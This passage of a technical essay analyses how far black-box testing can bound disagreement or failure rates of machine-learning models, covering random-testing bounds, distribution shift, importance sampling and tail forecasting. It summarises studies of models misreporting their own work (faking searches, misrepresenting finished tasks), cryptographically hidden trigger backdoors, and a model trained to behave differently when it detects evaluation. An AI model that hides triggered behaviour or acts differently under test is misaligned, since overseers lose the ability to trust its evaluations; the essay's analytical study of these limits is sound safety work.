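The BERT models and the image classifiers had already learned different functions, but the standard tests contained few or none of the inputs that reveal the differences. If one in a thousand of the 9,815 standard examples for BERT resembled a subject-object swap, going from 0% to 66.2% accuracy on those examples would raise the overall score by less than 0.07 points, or six or seven examples. The scores of the 100 runs were spread over 1.2 points. Swaps would have to make up about 1.8% of the test set to produce a gap that large on their own.

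A larger test set from the same source would measure the average more precisely without giving the rare cases any more weight. Picking the run with the highest score wouldn't help much either, because the scores barely correlated with performance on the unusual inputs.

In the city experiment, models with quite different maps could have almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts statements about distances and other relations. The ordinary test after fine-tuning also missed the difference, because models with poor maps still learned the fine-tuning questions. Yang and Park found that these models did so by altering their internal representations more than the good models did. When the researchers added a penalty on such changes, the poor models could no longer fit the questions well. Accuracy on ordinary questions, which had been near the maximum for most models,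 now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

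## How many agreeing test inputs are needed to bound disagreement

Random tests can show how often two models disagree, which tests chosen to separate them cannot. If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in later use, a run of agreements gives an easily calculated upper bound on the disagreement rate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose two models disagree on a share ε of inputs. They agree on a random input with probability 1 − ε, and on all of m independent random inputs with probability

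$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

If ε is 1%, the models agree on 100 inputs in a row 37% of the time, but on 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time. After 300 agreements one can therefore rule out a disagreement rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, because so high a rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the ceiling for any number of tests:

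$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Agreeing tests needed | Time at one test per second | Disagreements in a billion uses at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 3 thousand | 50 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 35 days | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 95 years | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the upper bound on the disagreement rate from about 3/m to 4.6/m, so keeping the same bound takes only about 50% more tests. The rate can still be bounded if a few tests disagree. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.7/m with one disagreement among the m tests and 6.3/m with two.

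The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the number of possible inputs or how the models were trained. Three thousand agreements give the same bound for two large language models as for two classifiers of ten-bit strings, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. This is consistent with the counting argument, because although vast numbers of functions agree with a given model on any 3,000 inputs, any particular function that disagrees with it more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of agreeing with it on all of 3,000 fresh random inputs.

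The 3/m bound requires fresh inputs, meaning ones not used to train or choose the models. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate replacements for a model, each of which disagrees with it at a rate of exactly 3/m. Each candidate has a 5% chance of agreeing with it on all m test inputs, so if their results are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does. A ceiling of about 7.6/m holds for all 100 at once with 95% confidence. Agreement on the training examples also gives no 3/m bound, because training adjusted the models to fit those examples.

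The bound is rarely useful for comparing separately trained models. The CIFAR-10 networks that Jordan trained disagreed on about 4% of test images, so a random sample of 100 images would almost always include a disagreement. The bound is more useful for comparing a model with a near-copy, such as a compressed or slightly updated version. It also applies to any other yes-or-no event, including a single model's failures, and most of the practical evidence concerns failures.

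### What a million agreements leave open

If two models agree on all of a million test inputs, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is three per million uses. A service with a billion uses a day could still have 3,000 disagreements a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take three billion agreeing tests, or three days' worth of real use.

The ceiling also applies only to the average disagreement rate over all uses. If one use in 100,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a million random tests will include about ten such cases. If the models agree on all ten, that only rules out a disagreement rate above 26% on that subject.

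Comparing the models on every input is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish that no one will type, so two models could disagree on nearly all of them and still rarely disagree in use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a method close to the ideal of testing on random inputs from real use. The researchers took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

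The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. The 3/m bound covers only random sampling error, so it does not account for errors of this kind.

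For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a sample can miss rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

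### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the same arithmetic decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the usual requirement for such systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

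$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A flight-control program that reads ten inputs per second reads 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure during the flight at 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure on each input, p, can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

At that level, the average time to the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can seldom afford more than ten. By the 3/m rule, showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long in either case, with no failures.

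Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is hard to check because joint failures would be so rare. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million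 inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Image classifiers with equal loss also share many of their errors, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that both are right.

An exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. If it receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Testing language models can also be sped up, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel.

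Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion about requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some aircraft equipment. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that at that scale, doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs can matter more than the number of tests. They also explained that what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can pay for, and denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some readers had inferred. Requirements had also become stricter since 1993. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each time it was called on, and the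 system for a proposed newer design needed 10⁻⁹.

Comparing two models doesn't require knowing the right answer, but if the outputs are free text, a person or program must still decide whether two differently worded answers count as the same. A judge that misses half of all real differences at random only doubles the upper bound on the disagreement rate, from 3/m to 6/m. But if the judge always misses one kind of difference, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

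### When the outputs are random

So far we have assumed that each model gives one fixed output per input. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, two samples from it will disagree half the time. A useful comparison therefore requires estimating how often each model gives each answer, which takes many samples per prompt.

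Suppose one model answers "yes" to a prompt 50% of the time and another does so 51% of the time. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (the significance level). The standard formula for the number of samples from each model is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.4999}{0.0001}\approx 39{,}000$$

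The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Telling 50% from 60% takes only about 385 samples from each model, since the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A tester who can read the probabilities directly doesn't need to sample for a one-token answer. Long answers still require sampling, because the probability of a general property such as "contains harmful advice" is spread over too many possible texts to add up.

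Testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

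An automatic judge classified the answers, and its errors also accumulate over 10,000 tries per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. Its errors can't be that common for every model, because it flagged an answer to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, but they could account for part of the totals.

Knowing a model's output probabilities for one prompt may reveal little about its probabilities for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Qwen would give a harmful answer rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

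### Can millions of answers identify a model?

The 3/m bound applies to two functions that stay fixed during the test. Researchers who compare neural networks with human perception have a harder problem, because they usually adjust each network to fit the human data first. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this procedure can identify the right network when researchers already know which one it is.

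Avitan and Golan started with 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They fitted each of 20 vision models to these judgements by a linear transformation of its internal vectors. They then used one fitted model at a time to simulate judgements with about as much randomness as the human ones. They refitted all 20 original models to the simulated data from scratch and checked which best predicted judgements about new pictures. If the procedure worked, the best predictor would be the model that had produced the data.

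With a few thousand training judgements, the model that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 judgements it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic. One model repeatedly ranked first on data that others had produced, and four of the 20 ranked on average below second place on their own data.

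Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters didn't help. Stricter fitting, which let the models change less, made them easier to tell apart but worse at predicting the human judgements. The fitting appears to cause a large part of the problem, because models that had changed a lot to match people were harder to recognize. These percentages depend on the 20 models chosen, and with 30 models the success rate levelled off near 70%. Millions of answers can therefore be enough to measure precisely how well a model predicts, yet too few to identify which model produced them.

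### Testing where failures are likely

Plain random sampling is inefficient because most of the inputs it tests produce no failure. This inefficiency matters more for measuring a failure rate than for bounding it. About 300,000 tests without a failure put the rate below 10⁻⁵, but measuring a rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes ten million tests.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by testing suspicious inputs more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose all of a model's failures occur in a group that makes up one input in 1,000, and the model fails on 1% of that group. The overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵, so plain sampling finds one failure per 100,000 tests on average. A tester who draws half of the tests from the group finds one per 200. The group is 500 times as common in these tests as it is among ordinary inputs, so each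 failure counts as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimated rate is still 1/200 × 1/500 = 10⁻⁵.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that finds such groups automatically. It starts with random tests, shifts the sampling towards inputs similar to those that caused failures, and repeats. Kim, Gu and colleagues applied it to school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers could be changed, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem. Failures clustered strongly. On one problem about juggling balls, roughly 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

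The method needed up to 156 times fewer tests than plain sampling, though for most combinations of model and problem it needed between about 1.5 and 20 times fewer. It also distinguished between models that looked equally good. On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9%, but one failed 0.0254% of the time and another 0.0614%.

The method saves runs only if failures are clustered, and it must find at least one failure before it can shift the sampling. Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million runs, they reported the standard upper bound for plain sampling, 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is 5.3 per million rather than 3 per million because they used a two-sided 99% interval. The method can measure a known weakness with fewer runs, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on the failure rate from weaknesses that no test has found.

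Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to random outputs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

#### Climbing towards the rare event

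If the behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can approach the extreme cases in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for answers that run on for at least 20,000 tokens, using only the models' prompts and answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to high reasoning effort, the procedure went as follows:

1. They tried 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens.
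2. They made small random changes to these prompts, kept only changes whose answers stayed above 878 tokens, and so built a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of these answers had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the step, and the next threshold was 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last set, about 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

Each of the three thresholds keeps one case in ten, so the estimated probability is

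$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.335\approx 3.4\times 10^{-4}$$

The whole run took 3,700 tests. With that many tests, plain sampling would have produced only one or two such answers, too few for a good estimate.

In the four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues also used plain sampling, the two methods agreed within the margin of error. The researchers don't claim their method is accurate for much rarer events. The probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, built from random numbers and the token vectors of a small language model, so they aren't rates in real use. Switching to a different small model could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100. The method can still compare models when the prompt distribution is the same for all of them. The estimates ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, a smaller open model.

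Climbing works only if milder cases lead towards severe ones. A prompt that produces a long answer may be a small change away from one that produces a longer answer. But if two models disagree only when a prompt contains one exact phrase, similar prompts without that phrase may show no sign of the disagreement.

#### Forecasting from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of unwanted outputs across more prompts than they tested. They measure the probability of the unwanted output for each test prompt, however small, and then examine how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They model the negative logarithm of that highest probability as shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

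For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million probability of producing the unwanted output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 probability. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, a reduction of one third. If each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces the value by another third, the next value is 6.1, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%. The worst of 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7%. This forecast can be made even if no test has produced the unwanted output.

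Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that the extreme probabilities follow a particular curve, called a Gumbel tail. It fits that curve to only the ten highest values, so a few unusual prompts can shift the forecast considerably.

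This is extrapolation, like the bug-removal trend that Butler and Finelli examined. They warned that a model accurate at moderate failure rates may not hold at very low ones. Jones and colleagues have better support within their range, because they checked their forecasts against samples up to three orders of magnitude larger, the same increase as from a million tests to a billion uses. But their forecasts started from at most 1,000 prompts, and nobody has yet run the billion-prompt test that would show whether the same curve holds there.

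## Testing on one population of inputs and using the model on another

The 3/m bound on the disagreement rate holds only if each kind of input is as common in testing as in later use. This is rarely exactly true, because new customers ask new questions and developers often test on inputs that never resembled real use. How much the bound weakens depends on how much these frequencies differ.

### Inputs that become more common

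Suppose no input is more than W times as frequent in use as in testing. Let D be the set of inputs on which two models disagree, and ε their disagreement rate in testing. Each input in D can then add at most W times as much to the disagreement rate in use as it adds to ε:

$$\sum_{x\in D}p_{\text{use}}(x)\;\le\;W\sum_{x\in D}p_{\text{test}}(x)=W\varepsilon$$

If the models agree on all of a million tests, the upper bound on ε is 3 × 10⁻⁶. If W is 1,000, the upper bound on the disagreement rate in use is 0.003. For a service with a billion uses a day, this raises the bound from 3,000 disagreements a day to 3 million, and lowering it to 3,000 again would take a billion tests with no disagreements.

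The true rate reaches Wε only if every disagreement falls on inputs whose frequency has risen by the full factor W. This case is pessimistic but not absurd, because Pythia models with different seeds agreed least on rare tokens, and the frequency of rare inputs can rise by the largest factor.

Engineers who test the protection systems of nuclear plants use the same ratio. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with five kinds of incident. A system passes 3,000 tests, which puts its failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Only six of those tests, or 0.2%, cover the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real incidents, W is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. Six passes limit the failure rate on that kind to 39%, so an exact calculation gives 39% of 10.2%, or 4.0%.

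More tests of the rare kind fix most of this. Adding 300 increases the total number of tests by 10%. If any one kind then becomes more common by ten percentage points, the bound can rise by a factor of at most 2.3 instead of 40. With 300 more tests of every kind, it doesn't rise.

Prompts to a language model don't sort neatly into five kinds. Either W must hold for every prompt, or the tester must assume that the mix of prompts within each kind stays the same. W can also be enormous for two populations of prompts that look similar, because small differences multiply over a long text. If each of a prompt's 100 tokens is 10% more likely in use than in testing, given the text before it, the whole prompt is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely.

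A tester who knows how common each kind of input will be can also reweight old results, as in importance sampling. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this approach. Reweighting gives an estimate instead of a worst case, but it can't add information. If a group of inputs makes up a tenth of use and has only six tests, those six results carry a tenth of the weight in the estimate.

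### Inputs that testing never produces

If the model can receive an input in use that has probability zero in testing, W is infinite and no bound follows. Two models could agree on every test input and disagree on every input that testing leaves out. The BERT models are a partial example, since they agreed on most standard examples but differed widely on subject-object swaps. Reweighting doesn't help either, because there are no test results on the missing inputs to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, such as those involving images and text.

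If we know the share s of inputs in use that are new, we can again bound how often the models disagree. They can disagree on all of that share and on at most Wε of the rest, so they disagree on at most Wε + s of inputs in use. With the numbers above and 1% new inputs, that limit is 1.3%. The tests can't measure s, so it has to come from data about use.

Ordinary changes in what people ask a chatbot seem to cause far less error than the worst case. Williams and colleagues separated the errors in their GPT-5.4 forecasts by source. If their simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, starting from conversations with the previous model would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5. They also tried replacing recent private traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a small increase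 for prompts two or three years out of date.

Forecasts are much less accurate for new kinds of use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked separately at six failures that mostly concern agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. These include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Forecasts from WildChat, which has few conversations of this sort, had errors about 37 times as large for these failures as for the others.

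Both studies measured how often a single model misbehaves, not how often two models disagree. They also used only about 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, so they couldn't measure failures much rarer than one in 100,000. Claims about such rare events are the ones a large W weakens most.

### Two models that random tests can't separate

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proved that, in the worst case, no analysis of the same tests can improve on an upper bound that grows by a factor of W. The result applies to any method of estimating risk from black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Risk here means average loss in use, with each loss between 0 and 1.

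The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on certain trigger inputs. These triggers have frequency ε in testing and δ in use, and the unsafe model's average loss on them is higher by L. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers rarely drive a self-driving car in snow, but its buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

The core of the argument is short:

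1. A set of m random tests contains no trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. In that case both models produce the same results, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates.
3. Their true risks differ by δL. Any single number is off by at least δL in total across the two models, or δL/2 on average.
4. The expected error, averaged over the two models, is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, and for at least one of them it is that large.

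Srivastava takes a longer route, through a general result on telling two hypotheses apart, and loses a factor of two on the way. The published bound is

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose triggers occur once in a million tests (ε = 10⁻⁶) but make up a tenth of use (δ = 0.1), and L = 1. After m = 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the tests have about a 90% chance of missing the difference between the safe and unsafe models altogether. The minimum error is about 0.023 (or 0.045 by the direct argument), while the unsafe model's risk is 0.1 higher than the safe one's.

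The frequency-ratio bound is consistent with this. W is at least 100,000 and 3/m is 3 × 10⁻⁵, so their product is at least 3, which doesn't limit a rate that can't exceed 1. With three million tests, the chance of missing every trigger falls to 5% and Srivastava's minimum error falls to 0.0012.

The bound holds even if the tester knows both candidate models and both frequencies, as long as the test inputs are drawn at random from the testing population. It doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the model's internals or who thinks to test the car in snow. It also doesn't show how common such pairs are. Srivastava built them for the worst case and states that the results don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

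### Choosing what to test

A tester who picks the inputs doesn't have to wait for rare ones to turn up. If the tester knows which input to try, one test is enough for a trigger that random testing would produce once in a million tries.

Without any such knowledge, choosing which inputs to test helps little. Suppose two models give the same output on all N possible inputs except perhaps one. Each test where they agree rules out only the input tested. In any order, the exception could come last, so finding it can take N tests. Testing in random order finds it after about N/2 tests on average. This is practical for a million inputs but not for the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

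Real differences are usually less isolated. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that the inputs on which ordinary programs fail tend to cluster in blocks or strips more often than they appear as scattered points. The methods it surveys therefore spread the tests out. For example, one method generates several random inputs and tests only the input farthest from all earlier tests.

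Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of a million inputs arranged in a row. If those 1,000 are consecutive, testing every thousandth input is certain to find one within 1,000 tests, while random testing needs about 3,000 tests, roughly three times as many, for a 95% chance. If they can lie anywhere, no fixed order of tests, evenly spaced or not, guarantees finding one before test 999,001.

Using feedback from earlier tests can help much more. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) looked for inputs on which a network and a copy of it that uses 16-bit numbers disagree. The program makes small random changes to known inputs and keeps a changed input if the network's internal activity on it is unlike any seen before. It then makes further changes to the inputs it has kept, so it gradually reaches less familiar inputs. This search found disagreements, whereas a random search of the same size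 found no new ones. The method isn't purely black-box, because it uses the network's internal activity, but tracking only the final scores, or the layer before them, often worked well.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar advantage on newer systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. With the same number of queries, guided search beat random search in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one combination, guided search scored 12.68% on the paper's measure of success and random search scored 1.13%. Guided search relies partly on how close an input is to a point where the model's answer changes, which helps only if errors lie near such points.

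A guided search, like other tests chosen to separate two models, can't show how often the models disagree. If the search finds no disagreement, that rules out disagreement only on the inputs it tried, unless the tester can justify an assumption about how differences cluster.

### Triggers scattered at random

Srivastava also has a bound for testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers. To make their choices useless, the proof scatters the triggers at random. Each input is a trigger with probability ε, and testing up to m inputs reveals nothing about any other. However the tester chooses, m tests hit a trigger with probability at most mε. The minimum error is then

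$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers as before, this comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 100,000 times smaller than 0.023.

This is because δ has dropped out. Triggers scattered at random make up a share ε of any fixed population on average, including the inputs in use. The unsafe model's risk is therefore, on average, only one in a million above the safe one's. A tester who ran no tests and always reported the safe model's risk would have an average error of at most one in a million. So the theorem shows only that testing can't do much to reduce an error that is already tiny. It doesn't support the claim that a tester who chooses inputs well could still miss a danger affecting a tenth of use. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't produce so large a gap.

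The theorem also depends on an unstated condition, that the model's use is spread over far more inputs than the tester can try. If the model is only ever used on the same 100 inputs, a tester who tries all 100 knows the risk exactly, but the formula still gives an error above zero.

A much larger minimum error follows if the tester doesn't know which inputs will be common in use. Suppose a single input, picked at random from N, will make up a share δ of use, and the unsafe model differs from the safe one only there. Then m tests miss it with probability at least 1 − m/N, and the two-model argument gives a minimum error of

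$$\frac{\delta L}{2}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)$$

With δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 10⁴⁷ inputs, this is 0.05 for any number of tests that anyone could run. Choosing the inputs helps little here because the tester doesn't know which inputs the models differ on or which ones users will supply. Knowing either would be enough to find the difference in one test.

Srivastava also gets a large gap, but by using cryptography. Each input contains two strings, and the unsafe model misbehaves only if a secret function turns the second string into the first. With 128-bit strings, a random pair matches about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Someone with the key can make a matching pair for every first string, so every input in use can be a trigger. A tester without the key has no feasible way to find a trigger, given standard but unproven assumptions about such functions. The tester must also be unable to compute the function,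 because otherwise they could pick any second string and work out the first. This construction hides a behaviour on purpose, and nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary training would produce it.

### When the model can recognize a test

A model that responds differently when tested breaks the assumption behind all such bounds, which is that its outputs in testing are a fair sample of its outputs in use; Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this case the subject of a theorem. The theorem concludes that no behavioural test can establish whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it follows the intended aims in every situation. It has three assumptions:

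- The tester sees the model's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- Models may respond to a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- Two models with different aims behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption, because no test can tell two models apart if they behave identically in every test. It would still follow without the second assumption, the signal, just as millions of functions fitted the same 1,000 ten-bit inputs without detecting any signal. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Whether it matters for a given system depends on whether training could plausibly have produced the second model, which the theorem assumes.

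To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced real use. On new prompts, the model always printed the right label if the announcement had the exact wording from training. With reworded announcements, it printed the right label in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases and 1 of 1,440 real-use cases. A switch of this kind is therefore easy to train deliberately, but this one depended on particular words, and a tester who tried both announcements would have found it immediately.

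A further result in the same paper is more informative, because it limits how much a model's behaviour can change. Suppose that testing and use are equally likely, and let I be the information, in nats, that the model's inputs carry about which of the two is happening. The total variation between its outputs in testing and in use is then at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If the inputs carry no information about which population they came from, the outputs have the same distribution in both populations. If I is 0.0002, the two output distributions can differ by at most 2%. If every input identifies its population, I is 0.69 and the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules out no difference.

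Many standard tests are close to that last case. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations that began with real users' messages. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and a better detector might still separate the simulated conversations from the real ones. But drawing test inputs from real use removes the most obvious cues and also keeps W small.

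## Which of the fitting functions training tends to find

Black-box testing fails worst when two models agree on every test but differ elsewhere. Such pairs always exist, because vast numbers of functions fit any finite set of data. But a function can fit the data perfectly and still be one that training would almost never find.

### Why counting functions isn't enough

Infinitely many hypotheses fit everything anyone has ever observed, including the hypothesis that bread will become poisonous next Tuesday. People and neural networks still often predict successfully, because they don't treat all these hypotheses as equally likely. They favour simple ones from the start, and in our world this usually works. In discussions of AI alignment, people sometimes argue that an AI system will almost certainly learn the wrong goals, because infinitely many goals fit its training and only a tiny fraction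 of them are the intended ones. This argument is flawed because the same reasoning would rule out all learning from experience.

Bayes' theorem makes the point precisely. For two functions f and g,

$$\frac{P(f\,|\,\text{data})}{P(g\,|\,\text{data})}=\frac{P(f)}{P(g)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\,|\,f)}{P(\text{data}\,|\,g)}$$

If f and g fit the data equally well, the last fraction is 1, so the odds between them after seeing the data equal the prior odds.

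In the ten-bit problem, 16,777,216 functions fit the 1,000 training labels. Suppose one of them is a simple rule. Each of the others is then the same rule with exceptions on some of the 24 unseen inputs. A learner who considers all the functions equally probable gives the rule a probability of one in 16,777,216. Another learner makes a function 1,024 times less probable for each exception, since it takes ten bits to name one of 1,024 inputs. All the functions with exceptions together are then only

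$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{24}-1\approx 2.4\%$$

as probable as the rule alone, so the rule has a probability of 97.7%. The number of fitting functions is the same for both learners.

This shows only that learning doesn't have to go wrong. A learner whose prior favoured a different rule that also fit the 1,000 labels would be just as confident in that rule, and the labels couldn't correct it.

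### The Occam bound

Short descriptions also give a guarantee about errors. Suppose someone fixes a language for describing functions before seeing any data. At most 2ᴷ functions have a description of K bits. A function with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), by the same reasoning as for a run of agreements between two models. The chance that any of the 2ᴷ functions is that lucky is therefore at most 2ᴷe^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every K-bit function that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

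$$\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

*Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives the same result for a set of functions of any finite size. If the set contains only one function, K is 0, and the bound at 95% confidence is 3/m. For the developer with 100 candidate replacements, the bound is 7.6/m. The K ln 2 term accounts for choosing the function after seeing the examples.

If K is a million, m is a billion and δ is 0.05, the bound is 693,150 divided by a billion, or about 0.0007. Two models that have million-bit descriptions and fit the same billion examples therefore disagree on at most about 0.14% of new inputs from the same source.

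A million bits can store only 62,500 parameters of 16 bits each, which is small for a neural network. A model with a billion such parameters takes 16 billion bits, and the same calculation gives a bound of 11, which rules out nothing. The bound is useful for such a model only if its function has a much shorter description.

The guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples, because the argument relies on random examples from that distribution to rule out wrong functions. A short description gives little assurance about a function's answers on other inputs. Suppose adding "but give a different answer after this phrase" to a function takes 200 extra bits. If the phrase never occurs in training, the altered function still fits, and its bound is only 0.00000014 higher.

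The bound is also weaker support for simplicity than its name suggests. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi objects that the result doesn't depend on the rules being short. The proof uses only the number of rules, so a list of 2ᴷ absurdly long programs, fixed in advance, would have the same guarantee. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth any better than choosing the one with the fewest occurrences of the letter "e". *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* also notes that these results are restricted to independent examples from one distribution, with no errors in the labels.

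### Singular learning theory

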